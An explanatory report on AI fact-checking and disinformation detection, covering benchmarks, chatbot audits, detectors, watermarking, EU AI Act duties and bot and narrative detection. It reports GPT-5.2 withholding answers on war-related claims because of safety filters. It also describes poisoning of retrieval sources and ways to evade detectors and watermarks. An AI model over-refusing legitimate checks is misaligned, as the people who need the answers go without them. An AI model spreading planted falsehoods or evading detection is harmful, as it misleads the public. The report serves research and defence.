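| Supported | 18% | 22% |
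| Refuted | 40% | 28% |
| Not enough evidence | 10% | 3% |
| Conflicting evidence | 6% | 2% |

The systems did worst on numerical claims, which need evidence to check and made up 39% of the total. A report that put the invented town's water increase at 18% instead of 8% would be a claim of this kind. The organizers think the new scoring method explains part of the gap between numerical claims and the rest, because the gap was smaller in the first competition. The winning system also earned credit for less than a fifth of the true claims. It did better on false claims, which made up 72% of the test.

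The scores understate how often the verdicts were right. A system can reach the right verdict using different facts from those the annotators chose and get no credit. When people rated a sample of the retrieved evidence, they judged about 79% of it mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% as covering little or none of the reference evidence. Changing the scoring method can also reverse a ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that under the previous method, which compared wording, the winner scored 0.41 and the fifth-placed team scored 0.49.

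Accuracy is much higher without the evidence condition. *ClaimCheck* reports that HerO, a system built on Llama 3.1 70B, correctly judged 75.2% of AVeriTeC's 500 development claims. InFact, which won the first competition using GPT-4o, correctly judged 72.4%. Always answering "refuted" would be correct for 61%.

In another respect, the competition was easier than real checking because the organizers added the annotators' own evidence to the supplied pages and found other pages by searching with the annotators' questions and answers. The winning system could therefore do well by searching this collection with only the text of the claim. When the organizers tested 20 claims on the open web, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for just six.

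The most worrying result is that when people read the retrieved evidence and judged it insufficient to settle a claim, the system had still declared the claim supported or refuted 70% of the time.

The 2026 competition moved to claims that combine text with an image. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) drew its claims from published fact-checks, and six teams entered the final test. The winner scored 0.5455, which does not show an improvement on 33.2% because the data and scoring differ. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) describes the third-placed system, which made one model call per claim and one reverse image search per picture to find where the picture had appeared before. Fairly simple systems have done well in both competitions.

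### LiveFact: judging news as it breaks

Fact-checkers publish after the event, while disinformation often spreads before the facts are known. *LiveFact* tests how models judge claims as evidence arrives. It uses 737 events collected from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025 and 25,064 related news items, about 34 per event. The items for each event are sorted by date into three sets. The first set stops three days before the date of the event's headline, the second on that date and the third three days after it. To respect copyright, the dataset includes only the headline, publisher and date of each item, so the models never see an article's text.

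An LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote the 4,392 claims, normally two real, two fake and two ambiguous ones per event, and the researchers reviewed each claim in at least three rounds. An event in a later *LiveFact* release, from February 2026, shows the difference between the labels. It was the restoration of a church angel in Rome that had come to resemble Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. The real claim was that someone painted over the angel after official investigations, and one fake claim was that the restorer had been arrested. The ambiguous claim was that the restorer had deliberately created the likeness as a political statement, which nobody could confirm from the headlines.

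*LiveFact* scores every answer twice, once against the claim's final label and once against the label a person could justify from the headlines available at that point. In the second score, a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until evidence for it appears. The table shows results for Qwen3-235B, the model with the best overall average.

| Evidence up to | Claims labeled "ambiguous" on that evidence | Accuracy, final labels | Accuracy, labels that fit the evidence |
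|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 84.2% | 52.3% | 66.7% |
| Headline date | 36.4% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Three days after | 33.9% | 82.1% | 82.0% |

Evidence clearly helps, since the same model's accuracy on the final labels rose from 52% to 82%. The 52% is a poor measure of checking ability, however, because before an event has happened, a model can only guess how claims about it will turn out. *LiveFact* describes a high score at this stage as a sign of bias or lucky guessing.

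For the earliest date, the fairer test is whether a model answers "ambiguous" when the evidence can't settle a claim. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would be right 84.2% of the time, and no model beat that. The best of the 18 models in the main test reached 82.8%, and a variant in a follow-up test reached 83.1%. The F1 score, averaged over the three labels, is a better measure. Always answering "ambiguous" would score about 30, while GPT-5.2 scored 64. The models did identify some of the 694 claims that the early headlines could settle.

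The same problem affects the *LiveFact* team's "reasoning gap", which is a model's accuracy, at the earliest date, on the evidence-based labels minus its accuracy on the final labels. The team takes a large gap as a sign that a model recognizes missing evidence, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, at 38 points. The program that always answers "ambiguous" would have a gap of 51 points. Llama 3.1 8B was right only half the time even with all the headlines available, so some of its apparent caution was probably a tendency to answer "ambiguous".

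Excessive caution was also GPT-5.2's main weakness. On the headline date, the evidence showed that 1,390 claims were fake. GPT-5.2 caught 83% of them and labeled only three real. It labeled 147 ambiguous and gave no answer for another 83, apparently because references to wars and political leaders triggered its safety filters. A moderator would much rather have these errors than fake claims labeled real. But a checker is most useful for breaking news about wars, and people have to check the claims it doesn't answer.

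*LiveFact* is easier than real fact-checking because of how its claims were produced. The model that wrote the true claims was told to base them on the collected headlines, and the systems under test received headlines from the same collection. Much of the test therefore consists of comparing a sentence with its source material. The systems also did not have to search for evidence. *LiveFact* measures how well they reach a verdict under these favorable conditions, on falsehoods that a single model was told to invent.

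The team repeated the test on 4,222 claims from December 2025 with eight open models. Qwen3-235B led again, rising from 52.2% to 80.5%, and again no model beat the "ambiguous" answer at the earliest date. Most scores moved by a few points between the two months, but DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 63.7% to 74.5% on the latest evidence. Such a large jump in an unchanged model suggests that small differences between models may not mean much.

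### Checking for remembered answers

Each monthly edition will eventually enter the training data of later models. To detect this, *LiveFact* includes a second version of every claim, with invented names in place of the real ones in both the claim and the headlines. "Trump", for example, might become "Wannetta". A model that reasons from the evidence should give the same verdict on both versions, while a model that has memorized the answer may lose track of it when the names change. The measure combines two numbers:

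contamination factor = Δ × OTR × 100

Δ is the drop in the model's score when the names change. The overturn rate (OTR) is the share of claims whose verdict changes.

To test the measure, the researchers deliberately trained three models on the benchmark's answers. With the latest evidence, one of them, Qwen3-30B, then scored 99.9% on the original claims and 84.8% on the renamed ones. Its average drop over all the scores was 15.24 points and its overturn rate was 34%, which gives a factor of 0.1524 × 0.34 × 100, or about 5.2, up from 0.08 before this training. The other two models' factors rose from below 0.2 to above 5.

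The factor of 0.08, which comes from an average drop of 4.9 points and an overturn rate of 1.53%, can't be right. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the latest evidence fell from 77.0% to 71.4% when the names changed, so at least 5.6% of its verdicts must have changed. That overturn rate would make the factor at least 0.27, which is still far below 5, so the measure does detect a model that has memorized the answers. The experiment doesn't show that it would detect milder contamination, such as a model having read a few later articles about the event. The drop of about five points in a clean model also shows that real names help for legitimate reasons, such as knowing who holds which office.

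### Combining outside evidence with signs of tampering

A web search may miss a falsehood in the post itself. If someone swaps one politician's face for another's in a photograph of a real meeting, a fact-checker may confirm that the meeting took place and approve the post. A tool that looks for tampering, on the other hand, will miss a false caption on an untouched photograph.

*D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) combines manipulation detection with evidence retrieval. The system feeds each post to HAMMER, which looks for edits in the image and caption, and to DEFAME, which searches the web, looks for earlier copies of the image and estimates where it was taken. If DEFAME refutes the claim, the verdict is "refuted". If DEFAME supports the claim or can't decide, HAMMER's result determines whether the system reports tampering. In a second version, an LLM decides the verdict from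 all the outputs, and users can then question it about its reasons.

| Test set | HAMMER | DEFAME | Combined by rules | Combined by an LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM4 (edited news photos and captions) | 90.7% | 64.1% | 93.6% | 82.4% |
| DGM4+ (fabricated scenes) | 18.1% | 78.2% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| VERITE (images out of context) | 41.8% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 69.4% |
| Fakeddit (Reddit posts) | 58.1% | 79.2% | 74.7% | 78.1% |
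| ClaimReview2024+ (fact-checked claims) | 44.5% | 38.6% | 30.8% or 47.7% | 43.5% |

The combined versions score higher on most rows, but the scoring weakens the comparison. On the first four sets, Amarasinghe and colleagues counted "not enough information" as a correct answer, so a system that always abstained would score 100%. DEFAME abstains often, and HAMMER cannot abstain. Eight of the nine categories in the DGM4 sample involve tampering, so always answering "tampered" would score 89%, close to HAMMER's 90.7%.

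The last row requires an exact match with the fact-checkers' label and is the closest to AVeriTeC. On that row, always answering "refuted" would score 43%, about the same as the LLM version. The rules scored 30.8% or 47.7%, depending on which tool ran first. DEFAME may have done so poorly because it ran on a small model, with 7 billion parameters. HAMMER's 18.1% on fabricated scenes is the most useful result in the table. A tool that looks for local edits has little to find when a generator has made the whole picture, so outside evidence becomes more important as fakes improve.

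### Checking in public

Many people now ask chatbots whether something is true, and most large chatbots can search the web for evidence. On X, users can ask the chatbot Grok about a post and get a public reply. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, sometimes within minutes. This resembles the changing verdicts in the experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues, except that Grok's answers were public.

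In July 2025, X also began letting AI programs draft Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to posts. As with human-written notes, a draft appears to the public only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past both find it helpful. People therefore review these notes before the public sees them, which is not the case for Grok's replies. However, the raters judge whether a note is helpful and may not have time to check its sources.

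The largest audit of 2025, published in October by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered general news questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and serious sourcing problems in 31%. The questions were ones a reader might ask about current events, not requests to verify a suspicious post, so the figures are not error rates for fact-checking. They do show that access to the web did not make the answers reliable. The chatbots have changed since then, and Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) argue in *CommunityFact* that fixed benchmarks are an incomplete guide to how models perform in public, fast-moving and multilingual settings.

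### When the evidence itself is false

Retrieval makes a model rely on the documents it finds instead of its memory, and people running disinformation campaigns can publish documents for it to find. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspected that they were meant for search engines and chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests.

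A study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* disputed this reading in August 2025. Its researchers asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and related subjects. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, often to say that the information was unverified or disputed. These references came mostly in answers to questions on which reputable sources had published little. The researchers concluded that such "data voids" explained the references and that there was little evidence of successful manipulation.

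Much of the difference between 33% and 5% comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed that the claim was true or asked for an article repeating it. Its 33% is closer to a worst case, while the other study's 5% is a better guide to what someone asking ordinary questions would see. The two findings are compatible because an operator can avoid competing with outlets such as the BBC by writing about something that nobody else has covered or by inventing an event.

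Researchers have also shown that attackers can plant documents in the collections that checkers search, or alter documents to make them rank higher in the search, as Wei and colleagues describe in their survey. Standard tests reveal little about how checkers handle any of this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that established benchmarks, including AVeriTeC, provide clean and complete evidence.

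The false lead test is a typical data void. The water company may not publish its results for weeks, and the town's only newspaper may be short of staff. If the operator posts the story on five invented local news sites, a search could return five articles that agree and nothing that contradicts them. A careful checker would notice that all five sites are new and none names a laboratory, and would answer "not enough evidence". In the AVeriTeC competition, systems earned credit on only 3% of the claims for which that was the correct verdict.

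## Does it help to know that a machine wrote or posted the text?

When a search finds only the operator's own websites, a moderator can still ask where the story came from. A language model may have written the five articles about the false lead test, and new accounts may be spreading them. Machine-text detectors examine the writing, and other tools examine the accounts, when they post and how often the same story recurs.

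### How a detector recognizes machine-written text

Some machine-text detectors are classifiers trained in the same way as veracity detectors, but on texts labeled "human" or "machine" instead of "true" or "false". They are also prone to relying on shortcuts, such as the house style of the newspaper that supplied the human-written texts.

Other detectors are statistical tests and need no labeled examples. A reference language model reads the text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next word. Models tend to choose likely words, and people choose unlikely ones more often. Fast-DetectGPT, which Bao and colleagues published in 2024, turns this into a normalized score:

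score = (log-probability of the text − mean log-probability of the alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

The alternatives are the words the reference model might have chosen at each position. A high score means the text is more predictable than the model's own random choices would be.

Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.6, another 0.3 and a third 0.1 at every position. The words it chooses then have a mean log-probability of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.898 per word, with a standard deviation of 0.562. Over 100 words, the total log-probability has a mean of −89.8, and its standard deviation is 5.6 because standard deviation grows with the square root of the length.

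| Invented 100-word text | Times the writer chose the 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 word | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a cautious setting | 78 / 20 / 2 | −68.5 | 3.8 |
| Chatbot on a more varied setting | 56 / 31 / 13 | −95.9 | −1.1 |
| Person | 55 / 30 / 15 | −98.8 | −1.6 |

A threshold of 2 would flag the chatbot on its cautious setting, but not the person or the same chatbot on the more varied setting. In a 25-word post with the same proportions, every score would be half as large, so the cautious chatbot would score 1.9 and would not be flagged either. A lower threshold would flag it, but would also flag more human posts by mistake, because chance alone moves scores by about 1 in either direction.

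### Short news-like posts in 2024

Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic tested detectors on posts of this kind in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (2024). They had six small open models continue CNN articles from their opening words, then cut every text, human or machine, to 500 characters. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written CNN texts. They kept that threshold when they changed how the models wrote, since a platform would not know which changes an operator had made.

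The table shows results for Zephyr, the model whose texts were hardest to detect. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely words, and a repetition penalty makes it less likely to reuse words. Electra is a pretrained network similar to BERT, and GPTZero is a commercial detector.

| Detector | Caught, normal settings | Higher temperature | Repetition penalty | Paraphrased | Human BBC articles wrongly flagged |
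|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra, trained on one model's texts | 93% | 77% | 59% | 71% | 32% |
| Electra, trained on three models' texts | 95% | 88% | 85% | 94% | 40% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 86% | 54% | 24% | 45% | 5% |
| GPTZero | 88% | 54% | 89% | 90% | 10% |

The Electra detector trained on three models' texts held up best against the changes but did worst on unfamiliar human writing. It wrongly flagged 40% of BBC articles, which Gameiro and colleagues think differ from CNN's mainly in using British English. Fast-DetectGPT did no worse on the BBC than on CNN, but a change of settings was enough to evade it. The researchers loosened GPTZero's threshold to compare the detectors at the same false-positive rate. Its default threshold is much stricter and wrongly flagged under 0.3% of human texts.

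If 2% of a platform's articles were machine-written, roughly the share that detectors have flagged in fact-checking archives, 10,000 articles would include 200 machine-written ones. At the rates in the table, the more robust Electra detector would catch 190 of these and wrongly flag 3,920 human-written articles, so about 5% of its flags would be correct. For Fast-DetectGPT, 26% would be correct if nobody changed the settings.

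Gameiro and colleagues distrust general benchmarks because detectors scored much higher on them than in the team's 2024 test. On RAID, a large benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT and an older OpenAI detector both caught 99% of news texts by a model closely related to Zephyr. In the 2024 test, they caught 86% and 57%, respectively. Fast-DetectGPT caught 95% of paraphrased texts in RAID but 45% in the 2024 test, although the team used a simpler paraphrasing method. The test's 500-character limit may explain part of the gap. The team also criticizes general benchmarks for omitting temperature changes and not measuring false alarms on new kinds of human writing. It recommends tests built for a particular use and updated as new models and evasion methods appear.

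The study assumed that operators would not retrain the models they used. Gameiro and colleagues call that assumption brittle, because an operator can adapt an open model on modest hardware with a fairly small set of texts. A model adapted to a particular kind of human writing would produce words that the reference model predicts less well.

The models in that experiment are now obsolete, but short posts remain difficult for detectors, especially in some languages other than English. In 2026, Macko and colleagues had to discard one detector's results in such languages because of false alarms. Older cues are also becoming less useful as models change. News Arena's *Beat AI disinformation easily now* (2026) gives the example of "delve", once a well-known sign of chatbot prose, and says that detectors built on such patterns are increasingly ineffective.

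Pooling an account's posts would help detect machine-written text, since 16 posts of 25 words provide as much evidence as one text of 400 words. This assumes that the same model wrote all of them. If an operator has taken over a real person's account, the pool could also include years of human-written posts.

### Marking text as the model writes it

A watermark is a signal that the developer builds into the text so that detection doesn't rely on guesswork. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, openly available since October 2024, adds one by slightly influencing the model's choice among likely words. In simplified form, the model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, assigns each candidate a 0 or a 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. If the numbers differ, the system keeps the candidate with a 1. Anyone with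 the key can later recompute the numbers and average them. The average is higher for marked text than for ordinary text, which averages about 0.5.

The mark is easier to detect when the model has more choice over the next word. With the earlier example's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, both draws produce the same word 46% of the time, and the key then has no effect. In the other 54% of cases, the kept word has a 1 three quarters of the time. The average is therefore 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.75, or about 0.635. That is 2.7 standard deviations above chance over 100 words, but only 1.35 over 25 words. If the model were 98% sure of the next word, the average would be 0.51, which is almost undetectable. The real system collects more evidence by running many rounds for each word, but its mark is also harder to detect in short texts and when the next word is predictable.

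Anthropic now watermarks text written by its Claude models. According to Android Authority, the company says detection works poorly on short samples and the watermark is weaker in factual passages. The second weakness applies to false articles, which depend on names, dates and figures that leave little room for alternative wording.

Steering a model's word choices lowers the quality of its writing only in very short texts, according to Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports this as her reply to critics who argue that it must make the writing worse. She says the drafters discussed a threshold with the main providers and set it at 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 words. A 500-character post has fewer than 100 words, so most social media posts are probably below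 the threshold.

A watermark also works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Anthropic can mark what Claude writes, but a person who downloads an open model controls the software that picks each word and can leave the mark out. The Chinese operation against Sanae Takaichi ran models on its own computers, so it could have done this. Someone who uses a marked model can have an unmarked one paraphrase the text, which replaces many of the words that carried the signal. Gameiro and colleagues did not test watermarks, but they cite work by Sadasivan and others showing that rewording still works against watermarks.

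The absence of a mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's key can only be used to estimate the likelihood that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't identify text from another company's model, even if that text is marked, because each company has its own key. It also can't connect the accounts in a campaign, because the mark contains no information about the user or the chat.

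### What the AI Act requires

Anthropic and other companies are marking text because the European Union's AI Act now requires it. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied to newly launched systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller firms (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

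The duty does not apply to systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. On a plain reading, this exception could cover some style rewriting and translation of false stories, since both leave the claims intact. It would not cover a request to invent a story.

A company may mark edited text anyway. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking output from every model launched in the EU since 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied, translated or formatted it. In the invented town, the reporter's accurate article could carry a mark that the resident's false post would lack.

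A separate duty requires visible disclosure. According to Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, it generally applies when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on certain topics of public interest, unless a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. That exemption suits newspapers that use chatbots carefully, but covert operators have no reason to disclose anything.

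### Machine authorship is weak evidence of falsehood

Even a perfect machine-text detector would be a poor test of truth. How much a flag reveals depends on how common machine writing is among false and true articles:

odds of falsehood after a flag = odds before × (machine-written share of false articles / machine-written share of true articles)

In the FakeNews collection that Macko and colleagues scanned, detectors flagged fake articles only 1.25 times as often as real ones. If 1% of articles were false, the probability that a flagged article was false would be 1.25%.

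The ratio could be much higher in some settings, but a platform would still flag many true articles. Suppose that models wrote half of all false articles and a fifth of the true ones. Among 10,000 articles, 100 of them false, a perfect machine-text detector would flag 50 false articles and 1,980 true ones. About 2.5% of the flagged articles would be false, and the detector would miss the other 50 false articles. If honest writers used chatbots as often as dishonest ones, the ratio would be 1 and a flag would not help distinguish true articles from false ones. If honest writers used them more often, a flag would be slight evidence that an article was true.

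The mistakes would also affect some honest writers more than others. Veracity detectors that treat machine style as a sign of falsehood already reject many true articles that a chatbot has paraphrased. Machine-text detectors can also misclassify text that people wrote without help from a model. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors of that time were biased against non-native English writers. People with smaller vocabularies tend to choose common words, which the statistical tests look for as a sign of machine text.

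Labels can do harm even when they are correct. Uuk cites a *Politico* article in which Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge refers to research showing that people engage far less with media when they know AI made it. An honest publisher who followed the rules could lose readers to a dishonest one who used a model that doesn't mark its output.

Machine-text detection is more useful when authorship is part of the deception. The operation behind "Manuel Godsin" supplied newspapers with articles under an invented byline. An editor could run a detector over all of a new contributor's articles, which would provide far more text to judge than a single post. A strong indication of machine writing would justify a phone call to the writer, but it wouldn't show whether the articles were true.

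### Account history

Posting history is harder to rewrite than text. Katyal (June 2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how well that history identifies automated accounts (bots), using 2,432 hand-labeled Twitter accounts, 1,045 of them labeled as bots. One set of 24 features described the account, including its age, follower counts and name structure. Another set of 12 described the user's biography and one sample post, mostly by counting words, links, hashtags and capital letters.

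Katyal compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human account. Guessing gives 0.5. Account features gave an AUC of 0.977, text features gave 0.830, and combining the two gave 0.981. On held-out accounts, the account-based classifier missed 11.8% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of people, while the text-based one missed 32.2% of bots and wrongly flagged 13.0% of people.

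Katyal simulated an operator who uses a language model by rewriting the bots' posts so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capitals resembled those in human posts. The text classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. In a harsher test, which replaced the text features with values drawn from human accounts, its AUC fell to 0.466. The account classifier's AUC stayed at 0.981 in both tests.

That stability follows from the design, since none of the account features depends on what a post contains. The posts were also rewritten by fixed rules rather than by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a classifier would perform on model-written posts. The text baseline was weak too, because it counted hashtags. A detector that compared the meaning of many posts from each account might have done much better.

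The larger problem is the choice of human accounts. Of the accounts labeled human, 46% had a verified badge, which Twitter at the time gave mainly to well-known people and organizations, compared with 1% of the bots. The geometric mean number of followers was close to 10,000 for the human accounts and about 175 for the bots. The classifier probably learned, in part, to tell celebrities from obscure accounts, so an ordinary resident with a week-old account could look a lot like a bot. The data is also from 2017 and 2018, before X began selling verification. Katyal did score 100 newer accounts, but they had no labels, so that test gave no error rates.

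Even at the reported rates, if one account in 20 were a bot, only about 58% of the flagged accounts would be bots. Some bots are also harmless, and some deceptive accounts are run by people. An operator can also buy or steal an old account. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in these accounts, such as six years of posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but did not test this.

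### The same story from many accounts

Groups of accounts can reveal what a single account hides. Because language models can reword every copy of a message, researchers now look for posts with the same meaning instead of the same wording. A network converts each post into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning, and a program compares the lists by cosine similarity:

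similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have 0. Two reworded versions of the false lead story should score high even if they share few words.

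In *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity*, Inman (2025) built a tool that scores tweets by their similarity to a chosen narrative and plots the scores over time. One test traced "The 2020 election was stolen" through Donald Trump's 2020 tweets. The similarity scores generally agreed with people's judgments on a standard set of sentence pairs, with some errors. A second tool groups similar tweets and has a language model summarize the narrative in each group. Inman contrasts this approach with a 2022 project in which 112 researchers identified 456 narratives by hand and still needed keyword searches to find them among more than 30 million tweets.

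A post that debunks the lead story could also score high for similarity, because it mentions the same town, test and water company. A person or another model would have to separate posts that debunk the story from posts that spread it. Grouping similar posts is still valuable because one fact-check can then cover every version of a story.

Comparing when accounts post, as well as what they post, can show whether they are working together. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) calls it a strong signal of inauthentic coordination when a cluster of accounts on X and TikTok shares the same complex narrative at the same time. Thousands of people will post within minutes that a prime minister has resigned because they have all seen the same news, but they are much less likely to arrive independently at the same four-part theory about a water company. Fans and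 activists also organize such posts openly, so coordination alone does not prove deception.

Timing and repetition can expose campaigns hidden in ordinary conversation. DFRLab's *How inauthentic accounts exploit Telegram comments to spread anti-Ukrainian narratives* (2024) analyzed more than 580,000 comments and found a pattern of accounts coordinating to amplify narratives. The accounts wrote in both Russian and Ukrainian, and some also appeared on Facebook. By posting under other people's messages, they reached readers without needing their own followers.

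### Comments that change the subject

Researchers at Cardiff and Sheffield have studied how such comments affect a discussion. In *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation*, Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts (2026) look for messages that try to force a conversation from one topic to another. News Arena gives an example in which one user remarks that Volodymyr Zelensky must be wondering how many foreign secretaries Britain gets through, and another replies by calling Zelensky a tyrant who bans his opposition. Both messages mention Zelensky, so a keyword search would not reveal the change of subject.

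The team labeled more than 1,600 comments under BBC News videos on YouTube for 25 features of online discussion. Of the derailing comments, 65% contained a leap in logic, 36% introduced an unrelated issue and 20% contained a personal attack. They were also much less likely to acknowledge earlier comments or express empathy.

To find such messages automatically, the researchers have an LLM read a comment and write several replies that a reasonable person might make. The system then compares the real reply with these expected ones and treats a large difference as a sign of derailment. It does not try to establish who or what wrote the reply, so a more fluent model would not help an operator evade it. Staying on topic would help, but then the reply could no longer derail the discussion. An operator might still change the topic gradually over several replies, each close to the one before.

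News Arena reports that the system correctly identified derailing comments around 77% of the time, about twice as well as systems based on the sentiment of individual words. The figure doesn't show how often the system flagged ordinary replies, which matters because people often wander off topic. Krykoniuk and colleagues found that the system approached the level of agreement between human annotators, but relied on different cues than the annotators did, which introduced some bias. They propose using it as an early-warning signal because derailment can be harmless.

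The method also can't catch a falsehood that fits the conversation. If a comment under an article about the invented town's water charges falsely claimed that the water had failed a lead test, it would be close to what a worried customer might say.
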